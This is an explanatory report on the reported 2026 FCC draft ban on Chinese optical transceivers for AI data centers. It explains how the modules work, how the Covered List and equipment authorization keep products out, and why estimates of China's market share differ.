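# The proposed US ban on Chinese optical transceivers for AI data centers

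## What an optical transceiver is and what the FCC has been drafting

An optical transceiver, or optical module, is a plug-in device that converts electrical signals to light for a fiber link and back. The fast models in AI data centers are metal sticks about 10 centimeters long. One end slides into a port on a switch or a server's network card, and a fiber-optic cable plugs into the other. Chinese companies make more than half of the world's supply, and their customers include American hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta).

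In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US telecom industry, was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), AsiaOne's reprint of a later Reuters report, says the concern is that Beijing could use the modules to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. No ban had appeared by early December 2026, though some headlines had presented it as a formal proposal and others as a danger that had already passed.

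### Why AI clusters use light

An AI cluster is a group of accelerators (chips built for AI computation) that work together on one job. A large model is too big for one accelerator to train, so engineers split the work across thousands of them. The chips must exchange partial results many times a second, and they sit idle while they wait for data.

Copper wire can carry this traffic, and over short distances it is the better choice because it is cheap and needs little power. But the faster an electrical signal alternates, the more strength it loses along the wire. A plain copper cable works over about two meters at 100 gigabits per second on each pair of wires, and about one meter at 200 gigabits, though chips in the cable's ends can extend that somewhat. This reach is enough to connect equipment within a rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers, but not much more. Light in a glass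 fiber loses less than a tenth of its power over a kilometer. Common data center modules reach 500 meters or two kilometers.

Operators therefore tend to use copper inside a rack and fiber between racks. Each server connects to a nearby switch, called a leaf, and the leaves connect to a second layer of switches, called spines. Very large clusters add a third layer. Every fiber link needs two transceivers, one at each end.

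### Inside a module

Data arrives from the switch as electrical pulses, slightly distorted by the circuit board. A signal-processing chip cleans them up and re-encodes them. A laser supplies a steady beam of light, and a modulator varies the beam's brightness to match the data. Current fast modules use four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits. At the other end of the fiber, a photodetector turns the light into a weak electric current, an amplifier strengthens it, and a second signal-processing chip determines which of the four levels each pulse had. Every module contains both a transmitter and a receiver, which is why it is called a transceiver.

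Some short-range modules need no separate modulator because the laser itself can flicker fast enough, while others put the laser and modulator on one chip. Indium phosphide, a semiconductor, is the usual material for the lasers and photodetectors in 800G and 1.6T modules, according to Wallstreetcn's September 2026 Chinese-language article *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*. Most of the signal-processing chips come from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom, even when a Chinese company builds the module, according to the same article.

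The remaining part is a microcontroller, a small computer that controls the module. It sends the switch the module's model number, temperature and laser power, and turns the module's channels on and off. Both the microcontroller and the signal-processing chip run firmware, the low-level software stored in a device. The security dispute is largely about these two parts, since lasers and photodetectors have no software to tamper with.

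Plug-in modules compete with co-packaged optics, which are optical parts built into the same package as the switch chip, so the switch needs no separate module. Wallstreetcn reports that an Nvidia executive announced in August 2026 that co-packaged optics had entered volume production, but the outlet does not expect them to fully replace plug-in modules in the short term.

### Speed generations, and how many modules a cluster needs

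The industry names transceivers by how much data they carry per second in each direction. An 800G module carries 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. A 1.6T module carries twice as much, 1.6 terabits, and a 3.2T module carries four times as much.

These totals are the sum of several parallel channels, called lanes. A typical 800G module has eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second. Each lane sends about 53 billion pulses a second at two bits per pulse, or 106 gigabits, and the excess over 100 is used for error correction. A 1.6T module usually keeps the eight lanes and doubles the speed of each to 200 gigabits. The obvious way to reach 3.2T is to double the lane speed again to 400 gigabits, which is hard because the laser, modulator, photodetector and electronics must all get faster together. GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, is working toward 400 gigabits per lane with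 US government money, according to Wallstreetcn. AsiaOne describes an October client note in which the bank Morgan Stanley expected production of 3.2T modules to ramp up only in 2028 and widespread installation to follow in 2029.

Suppose a cluster has 2,048 accelerators, each with one 800G network port, and every switch has 64 800G ports. To avoid bottlenecks, the designers give each leaf switch equal capacity in both directions, with 32 ports toward the accelerators and 32 toward the spine switches. The cluster then needs 64 leaf switches and 32 spine switches, with 2,048 links between accelerators and leaves and another 2,048 between leaves and spines. If all 4,096 links use fiber with a module at each end, the cluster needs 8,192 modules, or four per accelerator.

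The total halves to 4,096 if the leaf switches sit close enough to the accelerators to use copper, because the bottom links then need no modules. A third layer of switches adds two modules per accelerator. With the same 64-port switches, three layers can connect up to 65,536 accelerators, and an all-fiber network of that size needs 393,216 modules. These figures exclude spares and the separate networks for storage and management. AsiaOne's statement that some data centers need millions of transceivers is plausible on this arithmetic. At six modules per accelerator, a site passes one million modules at about 167,000 accelerators, although connecting them all would require switches with more ports or a fourth layer.

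### The August 2026 report

Reuters, citing four unnamed people, first reported on 4 August 2026 that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. The agency hoped to publish the measure in 2026 but might still change or shelve the plan.

The text of the draft is not public, and accounts of it differ on some details. Caixin's *U.S. Drafts Ban on Chinese Optical Modules, Exposing Mutual Supply Chain Risks* (2026), published within a day of the report, describes a ban that also covers "other data-center components". The Reuters report of November mentions only transceivers. Its sources are three people familiar with the situation, again unnamed, two of whom said officials were considering a ban only on transceivers of 3.2T and above.

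Almost everything known about the draft comes from anonymous sources speaking to one news agency, Reuters. The public reactions lend its report some weight, but they don't confirm it independently because they were responses to it. On 13 August, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group for technology companies, asked the FCC in a letter not to restrict transceivers, and the House Select Committee on China publicly urged the agency to go ahead. Lobbying by Microsoft and a handful of other firms is stronger evidence. Two of the November sources said these firms took the matter to White House officials within weeks, and companies with that much access would probably have learned if there were no draft.

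The main dates are these:

- October 2025: The United States and China agree on a trade truce. The US Commerce Department afterwards shelves curbs on Chinese data center equipment.
- 22 December 2025: The FCC adds foreign-made drones to its Covered List, the public list of communications equipment and services found to pose an unacceptable national security risk. According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), this is the first entry to turn on where a product comes from instead of which company makes it.
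- 23 March 2026: The FCC adds foreign-made routers in the same way.
- 22 July 2026: The FCC adopts an order on components from companies on the Covered List.
- 4 August 2026: Reuters reports that the FCC is drafting a ban on new Chinese transceivers.
- 7 August 2026: The FCC publishes a set of proposed changes to its equipment rules. The summary does not mention transceivers.
- September 2026: A bipartisan group in Congress introduces a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal government systems.
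- 11 November 2026: AsiaOne carries the second Reuters report. The FCC has still not addressed the issue in public.

The first entry supports the caveat that the FCC might drop its plan, since another department had already prepared restrictions on Chinese equipment in data centers and then shelved them when relations with Beijing improved. But the drone and router listings show that the FCC is willing to act against whole categories of foreign hardware. It has since added power inverters and advanced robotics devices to the list, according to *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a summary by the law firm Lerman Senter.

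### How "drafting" became "proposes"

In US administrative law, a proposed rule is a text that an agency has published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, usually with a deadline for comments. Companies and lawyers can read it and object, and the agency normally has to consider their comments before it adopts a final version. A draft inside the agency can also be called a proposed ban in everyday English, but outsiders have no published text to read and no formal chance to comment.

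Within a week, press coverage had blurred the difference between drafting a rule and proposing one. *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026), published on the day of the Reuters report, treated the ban as probable, and its headline suggested that buyers stock up. Caixin used "drafts" in its headline but "proposed curbs" in its second paragraph. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) used "drafting" in its summary, but its headline was about the ban's consequences. Three days after the first report, *FCC seeks to ban Chinese optical transceivers* (Electronics360, 2026) still described the agency as "drafting a rule" in its text. On 11 August, *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026), in Tom's Hardware, described the draft as a proposal.

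Loose usage is enough to explain the headlines, though a coincidence of timing may have contributed. On 7 August the FCC (2026) published a proposed rule on national security and communications equipment, with comments due by 8 September. Among other things, the rule would split the Covered List into entries that name producers and entries based on production location, require manufacturers to disclose the hardware and software components in their devices, and put an expiry date on equipment authorizations, the approvals that most electronic devices need before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. A hurried reader could have mistaken this rule for the measure that Reuters had described, but there is no evidence that anyone did, and Caixin's "proposed curbs" appeared two days before the notice. By November Tom's Hardware had returned to more careful wording. Its article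 *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* describes the FCC as only considering restrictions.

The distinction matters to companies waiting for a proposal and a comment period, because the FCC might impose the ban without either. The FCC listed foreign-made routers without publishing a proposed rule. One of its bureaus issued a public notice after another part of the government had made the necessary security finding. ITI evidently expected something similar for transceivers, since its letter asked the FCC to refrain from "adding" them to a list. Reuters's sources did not make clear in the November account which route the agency planned to take.

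### What Chinese transceivers "avoided" in September

*China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026), published in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES on 15 September 2026, does not settle whether the FCC will ban transceivers. It covers the order that the FCC adopted on 22 July, thirteen days before anyone reported a transceiver ban. Its opening sentence refers to "logic-bearing hardware components", which are the subject of that order.

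Before July, a company on the Covered List could not get FCC approval for its own new devices, but other manufacturers could still build its chips into theirs. The FCC called this a loophole and closed it. It now refuses to authorize a device that contains a logic-bearing component from a listed company if it would have refused the same device from that company. The definition covers any physical part that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second, and the chips in a transceiver run many times faster than that. Two of the comments the FCC received, one from David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute and one from Chris McGuire, named optical transceivers as examples.

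The second condition is that a company on the Covered List must have made the part. Wallstreetcn reports that the leading Chinese transceiver makers, including Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, were not on the list. Their modules therefore escaped even though the FCC had not exempted transceivers. A module from a listed company such as Huawei would not escape on these grounds.

The FCC had also asked for comment on a wider ban on components from any company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, whether or not the company is on the list. That ban would have covered Innolight and Eoptolink. The agency declined to adopt it "at this time", citing thin support in the comments and the practical difficulties manufacturers had described, but kept the question open for a later order.

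Reports in Korean and Chinese conflated the order with the rumored ban. Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, a report on the industry's relief that transceivers had been "excluded", drew on the South China Morning Post and reported that they had dropped out of the final rule after earlier reports of import restrictions. Wallstreetcn presented the rule as the feared decision, which had turned out to be mild. It also wrongly stated that the FCC had brought transceivers under the Covered List on 22 July. Transceivers appear in the order among the commenters' examples, and the FCC explains there that it has no authority to add equipment to the list on its own initiative.

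DIGITIMES itself had given nearly the opposite impression a month earlier in *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026), which covered the same order under its FCC document number. Both headlines are defensible, because the order extends to the kind of hardware found in a transceiver but does not apply to the largest Chinese suppliers.

When the order took effect, CFi.CN's *FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (2026) pointed out that the signal-processing chip and microcontroller inside a module run far above the 9,000-cycle threshold, so they could in theory bring the whole module under the rule. That would happen only if a listed company made the chip. A Chinese module with a Huawei processor would be covered, for example, but one with a Marvell or Broadcom processor would not. The order could therefore make it harder for Chinese module makers to replace American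 chips with some domestic ones, even though their finished products remain free to enter the US.

A July order produced headlines in September because it could not take effect until after it was published. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026) that the components rule takes effect 30 days after it appears in the Federal Register. Wallstreetcn gives 11 September as the planned publication date, and CFi.CN gives 13 October as the day the rule came into force. Lerman Senter had earlier given 8 September as the effective date, which would fit if the order had been published with the proposals of 7 August. The October date is more likely because it fits the 30-day wait, allowing for a holiday weekend, and the timing of the news coverage.

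### The position in early December 2026

Two months after the reports of relief, the FCC was still working on the ban and companies were lobbying against it, according to a November article carried by AsiaOne. Neither the White House nor the FCC had responded to questions. The September bill in Congress would not settle the issue, because it concerns what the federal government installs in its sensitive systems, while the FCC's measure would govern what private companies can import.

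As of 6 December 2026, there were no reports that the FCC had published the text of a ban, voted on one or listed transceivers. As in August, the FCC is reportedly drafting a ban but has neither proposed nor adopted one.

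## How the FCC's Covered List keeps a product out of the country

The FCC controls equipment authorization but has no general power to ban imports. Nobody may import or sell a device that needs this authorization and lacks it. Once a type of equipment is on the Covered List, the FCC must refuse to authorize new models. In its guide for manufacturers, *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects any ban on Chinese transceivers to work this way.

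### The approval behind the ban

Any device with a digital chip gives off weak radio waves that can disturb nearby radios. Congress gave the FCC the job of limiting such interference, so the FCC requires evidence that a device stays within the limits before the device goes on sale. A phone or a Wi-Fi router, which transmits on purpose, needs certification, which means that a recognized laboratory tests it and a private body acting for the FCC reviews the results. For many devices that emit radio waves only as a side effect, the manufacturer or importer can instead declare that the product complies, in a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, and the FCC keeps no database of these declarations.

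An optical transceiver sends data as light, but its chips emit radio waves like any others, which could bring it under the FCC's authority. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the breadth of that authority among the reasons the Trump administration turns to the FCC, even though the Commerce Department can also ban whole classes of foreign technology. It also cites the speed of the process, the ease of writing exceptions into a Covered List entry, and the difficulty of getting a court to undo one.

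Two laws extended the FCC's equipment authorization rules from preventing interference to protecting security. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 (the Secure Networks Act) required the FCC to publish the Covered List. At first, the list mainly stopped telecom carriers from spending federal subsidies on listed equipment. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 then required the FCC to stop authorizing that equipment. The FCC had proposed such a rule a few months earlier and adopted it in 2022. The ban covers both certification and suppliers' declarations, and listed equipment cannot use the exemptions that let some devices skip authorization. Applicants for authorization must certify that their product is not on the list.

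### From a security finding to a ban on new models

The process starts with a national security determination made outside the FCC. Under the Secure Networks Act, the determination can come from an interagency group with national security expertise, a single security agency such as the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), or the Commerce Department. A 2019 defense law in which Congress named five Chinese companies also counts as a determination.

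The equipment must also be capable of redirecting or exposing users' data, of letting someone disrupt a network remotely, or of "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk" to national security or people's safety. The last criterion is broad, though lawyers can dispute its limits.

For each of the recent product categories, the White House convened an interagency group. Goel and colleagues point out that National Security Council committees can reach these judgments quickly and with little formal process. The group sends its finding to the FCC, whose Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau maintains the list and usually adds the entry on the next business day. The finding on drones, for example, reached the FCC on Sunday, 21 December 2025, and the bureau listed them on Monday.

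After the listing, no new model in the category can get an authorization. Companies can keep importing, advertising and selling models that already have one. The authorization applies to the model, so this includes units built after the listing. But Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, warns that any new model or variant needs a new authorization. A Chinese factory could therefore keep shipping an approved 800G transceiver to the US, but not a 3.2T model that has no approval yet.

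### Why no public comment comes first

An agency normally asks for public comments because they might change its decision, but the FCC's position is that it has no decision to make here. In the FCC's *Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS) and UAS Critical Components Produced Abroad* (2025), the notice that listed foreign drones, the bureau concluded that the law required it to add the equipment. The FCC reads the law to mean that it must list equipment when it receives a proper finding and cannot list equipment without one.

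The interagency group therefore makes the real decision, and it has no comment period. Companies that know a finding is being prepared can lobby the White House and the security agencies, but they have no draft to respond to and no right to an answer. They see the reasoning when the FCC attaches it to the notice, and by then the ban is in force. Courts may have to settle whether the statute permits all of this.

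Reuters described the FCC as the agency drafting the ban, but under the same reading, the FCC cannot list transceivers until someone else finds that they pose a risk. One possible explanation is that FCC staff are preparing an entry while they work with the security agencies on the finding.

The FCC might instead be using its older powers over radio devices to write a rule, such as the wider ban on foreign-adversary components that it left open in July 2026. The commissioners would have to vote on that rule. Goel and colleagues describe the Reuters reports as about a Covered List entry, which favors the first explanation, but the published accounts do not rule out the second.

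### From named companies to whole categories

The list began in March 2021 with the five companies Congress had named: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The FCC later added the Russian software company Kaspersky and several Chinese telecom carriers. These listings are entity-based, meaning they apply to the named companies and their subsidiaries wherever they manufacture.

In December 2025 the FCC began using production-location listings, which cover all foreign-made equipment in a category, regardless of the manufacturer.

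| Category | Date of finding | Date listed | Changes by 21 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical components | 21 December 2025 | 22 December 2025 | Exemptions for drones on a Pentagon-approved list, drones with enough American content, and toys |
| Consumer routers | 20 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | FCC guidance on which devices count as routers |
| Power inverters | 27 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Narrower definition from 20 August |
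| Advanced robotic devices | 27 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | None |

Drones came first partly because Congress had set a deadline. A December 2024 defense law required a security finding on certain drones, but the interagency group covered every foreign-made drone, along with parts such as flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors. The group cited the risk of surveillance and attacks at the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics, and also argued that the United States needs its own drone industry in case of war.

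The list's router entry covers "routers produced in a foreign country", which could include the heavy equipment that carries a data center's traffic. But the FCC's guidance, as Goel and colleagues quote it, limits the term to consumer-grade devices that are mainly for homes and that customers can install themselves. The robot entry is broader than its name suggests. It applies to ground-based mobile machines over 4.4 pounds that work at a distance from a human operator and combine a sensor, a network connection and control software. Arnold & Porter notes that this includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers.

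A product assembled in the United States can also count as foreign. For inverters and robots, the test comes from the government's Buy American rules. Whatever the company's nationality, a product is domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If a company in Ohio assembles an inverter from $1,000 of parts, and $600 of that goes to American parts, the inverter is foreign-produced.

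The reasons for the listings have also widened. The findings on drones, inverters and robots each cite concerns about both spying or sabotage and reliance on foreign factories, and the FCC acknowledged in July that recent findings had covered dependence as well as direct compromise. A finding on transceivers could do the same, so it would not have to rest entirely on evidence that someone had tampered with a module.

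Every entry based on where a product is made has so far applied to all foreign countries, although Morrison Foerster notes that China is widely understood to be the target. Arnold & Porter therefore expects a transceiver entry to cover modules from any foreign factory, including American designs assembled abroad by contractors. That would be broader than the reported ban on Chinese transceivers. To ban only those, officials would have to name the Chinese manufacturers, as the early entries did, or write the first entry to cover a product category from a single country.

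### How the government corrected the inverter entry

A power inverter turns the direct current from a solar panel or battery into the alternating current that the grid and household appliances use. Many inverters now connect to the internet so that the owner or manufacturer can monitor them. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reproduces the finding in which the interagency group warned that foreign firms could use these connections to switch inverters off or collect data. The group also objected to the lack of a secure American supply.

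The 28 July entry applied to foreign inverters with components for remote communication or monitoring over Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or a "similar connection". It made no exception for inverters that never connect to the public grid. In *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, the law firm Wiley expected the entry to affect many industries, because battery backup systems use inverters everywhere from homes to data centers.

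The entry also conflicted with a federal tax credit for making certain energy components, including some inverters, in the United States. The credit and the Covered List used different tests of origin, so the government could subsidize an inverter as American-made but refuse to authorize it because it counted as foreign under the List.

On 19 August the Department of War sent the FCC a second finding, and the bureau changed the entry the next day, 23 days after the original listing. The FCC (2026) announced three changes:

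- The entry now covers only inverters that work in parallel with the utility grid and can sometimes feed power into it. The department reasoned that trouble in an off-grid inverter stays local and cannot threaten the wider power system.
- Inverters that qualify for the manufacturing tax credit no longer count as foreign-produced.
- The definition now expressly includes wired connections such as Ethernet, and inverters that are only designed to accept a communications component. The department maintained that the interagency group had meant to include these all along.

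*FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) described the agency as reversing course. That is fair for off-grid equipment, and probably for much of the backup equipment that never sends power to the grid. But inverters with both a grid connection and a remote link, the main concern of the original warning, stayed on the list, and the wording on wired connections closed a possible loophole for some of them.

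The entry read "Foreign-produced power inverters", followed by an exception for approved products, both before and after 20 August. The correction changed only the definitions. Anyone who wants to know what a future transceiver entry covers will have to read the attached finding, since the line on the list may give little detail.

The correction was quick, but the FCC needed a new finding from a security agency to make it, and again there was no formal comment period. A company that objects to the scope of an entry therefore has more to gain from persuading the Department of War or the White House than from persuading the FCC. Microsoft and other opponents of a transceiver ban have taken their case to White House officials.

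### Conditional Approvals

A Conditional Approval exempts a product or class of products from a category listing. The Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can grant one for drones, routers and inverters, but only the Department of War can grant one for robots. The applicant must disclose its corporate structure and supply chain and submit a plan for moving production to the United States. If a department approves, it tells the FCC that the product does not pose an unacceptable risk, and the bureau updates the list. The product still needs an ordinary equipment authorization.

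According to the FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft Systems and Routers* (2026), 18 makers of drones or drone parts and 19 router companies held conditional approvals by 21 August 2026. No inverter or robot had one. The first router approvals, for Netgear and Adtran, came 22 days after the FCC added routers to the list, while the first drone approvals took almost three months. Some approvals cover a single product, such as a Miri Technologies travel router, and others cover product families from companies such as Netgear, Amazon's eero and Nokia.

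Neither DJI, the largest Chinese drone maker, nor TP-Link, a router brand that began in China, appears among the approvals. The list does not show failed applications, so this is weak evidence about how the departments treat any one company. But several Taiwanese manufacturers hold approvals, as do European and South Korean companies. In practice, the exemptions have turned a ban on all foreign routers into something closer to a ban on Chinese ones, though every other foreign supplier still needs the Department of War's consent.

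Router approvals last about 18 months, after which the company must renew them. Drone approvals were due to end in December 2026, but since July they have continued indefinitely as long as the company keeps to its plan for American production and the product passes updated vetting. Approvals for inverters and robots are also indefinite, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. The government can withdraw an approval if the applicant lied.

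The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors tight restrictions, criticized the process in comments to the FCC, arguing that the agencies apply different standards and may therefore slow efforts to secure supply chains (FDD 2026). If the ban covered all foreign modules, delay would be a bigger problem for transceivers than for home routers, because data center operators buy transceivers in very large numbers on a construction schedule. The law doesn't guarantee that a transceiver entry would offer Conditional Approvals, but every production-location entry so far has.

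### Changes to models already on sale

Manufacturers often alter a device after its approval, for example to fix software bugs or replace a discontinued chip. The FCC calls an alteration a "permissive change" if it does not require a completely new authorization. Minor changes generally need no filing, while those that worsen the radio performance reported at certification fall into a second class.

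In October 2025 the FCC barred such changes to equipment on the Covered List. When the list expanded to whole categories two months later, the rule had the side effect of blocking software updates for existing foreign drones, including security patches. The FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology waived the rule for drones on 21 January 2026, a month after the listing. After that delay, it issued waivers on the same day as the listings, for routers in March and for inverters and robots in July.

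These waivers cover software and firmware updates that protect consumers from harm. The drone and router waivers now run until 1 January 2029, as does the one for inverters and robots, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026).

Changing hardware is harder because a company has to ask for a waiver and show good cause. Since May 2026 the office has granted one-year waivers that let router companies replace certain parts because of unavoidable shortages. AT&T, the cable industry's trade association and the manufacturer Sercomm have each received one. Wiley describes waivers for routers as routine, and its *Covered List Roundup* reports a first waiver for robotics.

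Limits on changing the parts in approved transceivers could matter almost as much as the ban on new models. If the laser or signal-processing chip in an approved module ran short, its maker might not be able to switch to another part without a waiver. The module could then remain legal but become hard to keep making.

### When existing models lose their protection

Under a procedure created in October 2025, the FCC can also ban further imports and sales of equipment it approved before the listing. People who already own the equipment can keep using it. Unlike the original listing, such a ban requires the FCC to ask for public comment and consider the public interest.

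The FCC first proposed using this power broadly on 27 March 2026, for previously authorized equipment listed in 2024 or earlier. Goel and colleagues report that it adopted the prohibition on 26 June. Because of the cutoff, the order covered older entries, such as those for Huawei and Hikvision, but not the drones and routers added to the list from December 2025 onward.

The FCC may act faster on newer entries. Huawei had been on the list for more than five years before the June order. On 17 July 2026, the FCC asked for comment on a similar prohibition for some of the drones and related equipment it had listed less than seven months earlier, in December 2025. Goel and colleagues conclude that the final stage for at least some products may be a phaseout of existing models.

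Under this precedent, the FCC could stop imports of transceivers it had already approved, so buyers may not be able to rely on them for years after a ban. The FCC would probably have to give buyers notice and a chance to object first, which could take about three months if the June order is a guide. Modules already installed in a data center could stay there, but spare parts and later expansions depend on continued imports.

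### What FCC 26-50 adds

The FCC adopted its order on components in July 2026. The same document, FCC 26-50, contains proposed rules, which the FCC published on 7 August. Comments on the proposals were due by 8 September and replies by 21 September.

**Components.** The FCC proposed to extend the July ban from digital components to every component from a listed company, and asked whether its legal authority covers even screws and nails. An alternative would be to presume that a device with such a part is unsafe unless the applicant proves otherwise. The FCC also asked about banning devices that contain a listed company's software or firmware, which it had declined to do in the July order for lack of support in the comments. Li described FCC 26-50 as a framework that extends to software and firmware, but the FCC was still considering that extension and had not adopted it.

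A hardware or software bill of materials lists everything inside a product. Applicants would have to name each component's producer and place of production, state the share of component value from each location, and report changes within 30 days. The FCC estimated the cost at up to $10,000 for a device's hardware list and under $5,000 for an existing software program.

The FCC has a practical reason to want this information. The day before adopting the document, it threatened to revoke the authorizations of Odyssey Robot, a company that allegedly passed off foreign drones as American. The FCC noticed only because Odyssey had volunteered the name of a US assembler, which denied assembling the drones.

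As a less burdensome option, the FCC suggested that applicants might disclose the origin of only a few critical components, such as semiconductors and optical transceivers. A company applying to sell a switch that contains optical transceivers would then have to report who made the transceivers and where. The FCC could adopt this disclosure requirement without restricting any transceivers.

**Relabeled products.** Under current rules, a company can sell another manufacturer's approved device under its own brand without retesting it. The FCC calls this white labeling and suspects that companies use it to avoid scrutiny. It cites Eken, a Chinese company whose video doorbells had security flaws that researchers exposed in February 2024. Within weeks, a firm called Converge Beauty obtained new FCC identification numbers for identical doorbells, using paperwork that Eken employees had signed.

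The FCC asked whether applicants should have to list every company that produced a device and disclose identical products sold under other names. It also sought comment on formally defining a company as a device's producer if it controls any major stage, including design. Eagle Electronics, an American maker of communications modules, objects, arguing that a US company should be able to take over a foreign design if it controls the later design work and the firmware. Its competitor Telit Cinterion wants a broader definition that would include any company that controls a device's software updates. The outcome would affect Chinese-designed transceivers that other companies manufacture.

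Companies can currently import up to 4,000 unauthorized units of a model for testing and similar purposes. The FCC proposed lowering that limit to 40 for equipment on the Covered List. It also proposed making the waivers for software updates to existing equipment permanent, and perhaps allowing minor hardware substitutions.

The drafting is inconsistent about equipment that was authorized before it was listed. One sentence proposes a general ban on marketing such equipment, which would end the protection for existing models. But the proposal on imports is written as if companies can still bring in this equipment until the FCC takes the separate step described above. The second reading fits the rest of the document better, but the FCC would have to settle the point in a final rule.

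None of this bans transceivers as a category. The FCC stated that the July order does not cover a company's components merely because the company makes products in a category listed by place of production. The proposals on relabeling and bills of materials would help the FCC find equipment already on the list. Adding transceivers to the list would still require a national security determination, which a comment period on FCC 26-50 cannot produce.

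The proposals could, however, make a later transceiver listing much stricter. The FCC has proposed requiring full certification for every device in a listed category, even those made in American factories, and asked whether to extend this requirement to future categories. If it does and then lists transceivers, American-made modules that could otherwise be sold on a supplier's declaration would need certification too.

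## How much of the supply is Chinese

TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, expects Chinese companies to hold 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for optical transceivers in 2026. This is the most exact figure behind the claim that Chinese companies make more than half of the world's transceivers. However, it measures what factories could produce, so it includes idle production lines.

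The trade publication I-Connect007 carried a longer version of the estimate, in which about 46% of world capacity belongs to three exporters that serve North America: Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group (CIG). If both percentages are shares of the same total, these three companies own roughly four fifths of Chinese capacity.

Other researchers count sales. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) gives Chinese shares of both units and revenue, and Cignal AI, an optical-industry research firm, tracks quarterly revenue. The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* reports figures from the research firm LightCounting for the fastest modules only. Young (2026), writing for the financial news site Bamboo Works, cites a much lower figure for Innolight from the company's share prospectus.

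| Share | Whose share | Share of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | All Chinese module makers | Contract manufacturing capacity | 2026, forecast | TrendForce |
| About 46% | Innolight, Eoptolink and CIG | Manufacturing capacity | 2026, forecast | I-Connect007 |
| Nearly two thirds | All Chinese module makers | Units supplied | 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| About 60% | All Chinese module makers | Revenue from data center transceivers | 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
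| About 60% | Suppliers with headquarters in China | Revenue from data center optical components | First quarter of 2026 | Cignal AI |
| Over 60% | Innolight and Eoptolink | Market for 800G and faster modules | Not stated | The Next Web |
| 34% | Innolight | Revenue from data center optical components | First quarter of 2026 | Cignal AI |
| About 27% | Innolight | Revenue from data center transceivers | 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
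| 21.2% | Innolight | Revenue from all optical interconnects | Probably 2025 | Young |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in Innolight's share comes from how widely each firm draws the market. Innolight's revenue in 2025 was 38.2 billion yuan, or about $5.3 billion at that year's average exchange rate. Its share depends on which total that sum is divided by:

- **All optical interconnects, including telecom networks.** Zhongji InnoLight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) cites a LightCounting estimate of $24.8 billion for this market in 2025. Innolight's share comes to 21%, which matches the prospectus.
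- **Data center optics only.** This market was just over $19 billion, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026). The share rises to about 28%, close to Counterpoint's figure.
- **Transceivers for AI only.** The total falls to $16.5 billion in TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026). Innolight would have 32% of it if all its modules went into AI systems, but some have other uses, so the true share is lower.

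The 27% and 34% figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. By Cignal AI's own measure, Innolight had only 25% of the market in the first quarter of 2025. Over the next year, the market doubled to $7.7 billion a quarter, while Innolight's sales grew faster, to $2.6 billion. That growth is plausible given the company's reported revenue of 41.8 billion yuan, or about $6.2 billion, for the first half of 2026. Reuters cited the 27% figure, which describes the market in 2025, but Innolight's position was stronger by the time the FCC's plan became public.

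Counterpoint's estimates that Chinese makers as a group supply two thirds of the units but collect 60% of the revenue are also consistent with each other. Together they imply that the average Chinese module sells for about a quarter less than the average module from elsewhere. Chinese makers may charge less for the same product, or some of them may sell more of the older, slower kinds, but the estimates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

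Revenue and capacity can also diverge because factories rarely all run at the same rate. And if a company such as Cisco sells a module that Innolight built, a count of revenue may credit the sale to Cisco although the factory is Chinese. The difference between 56% and 60% is too small to read much into.

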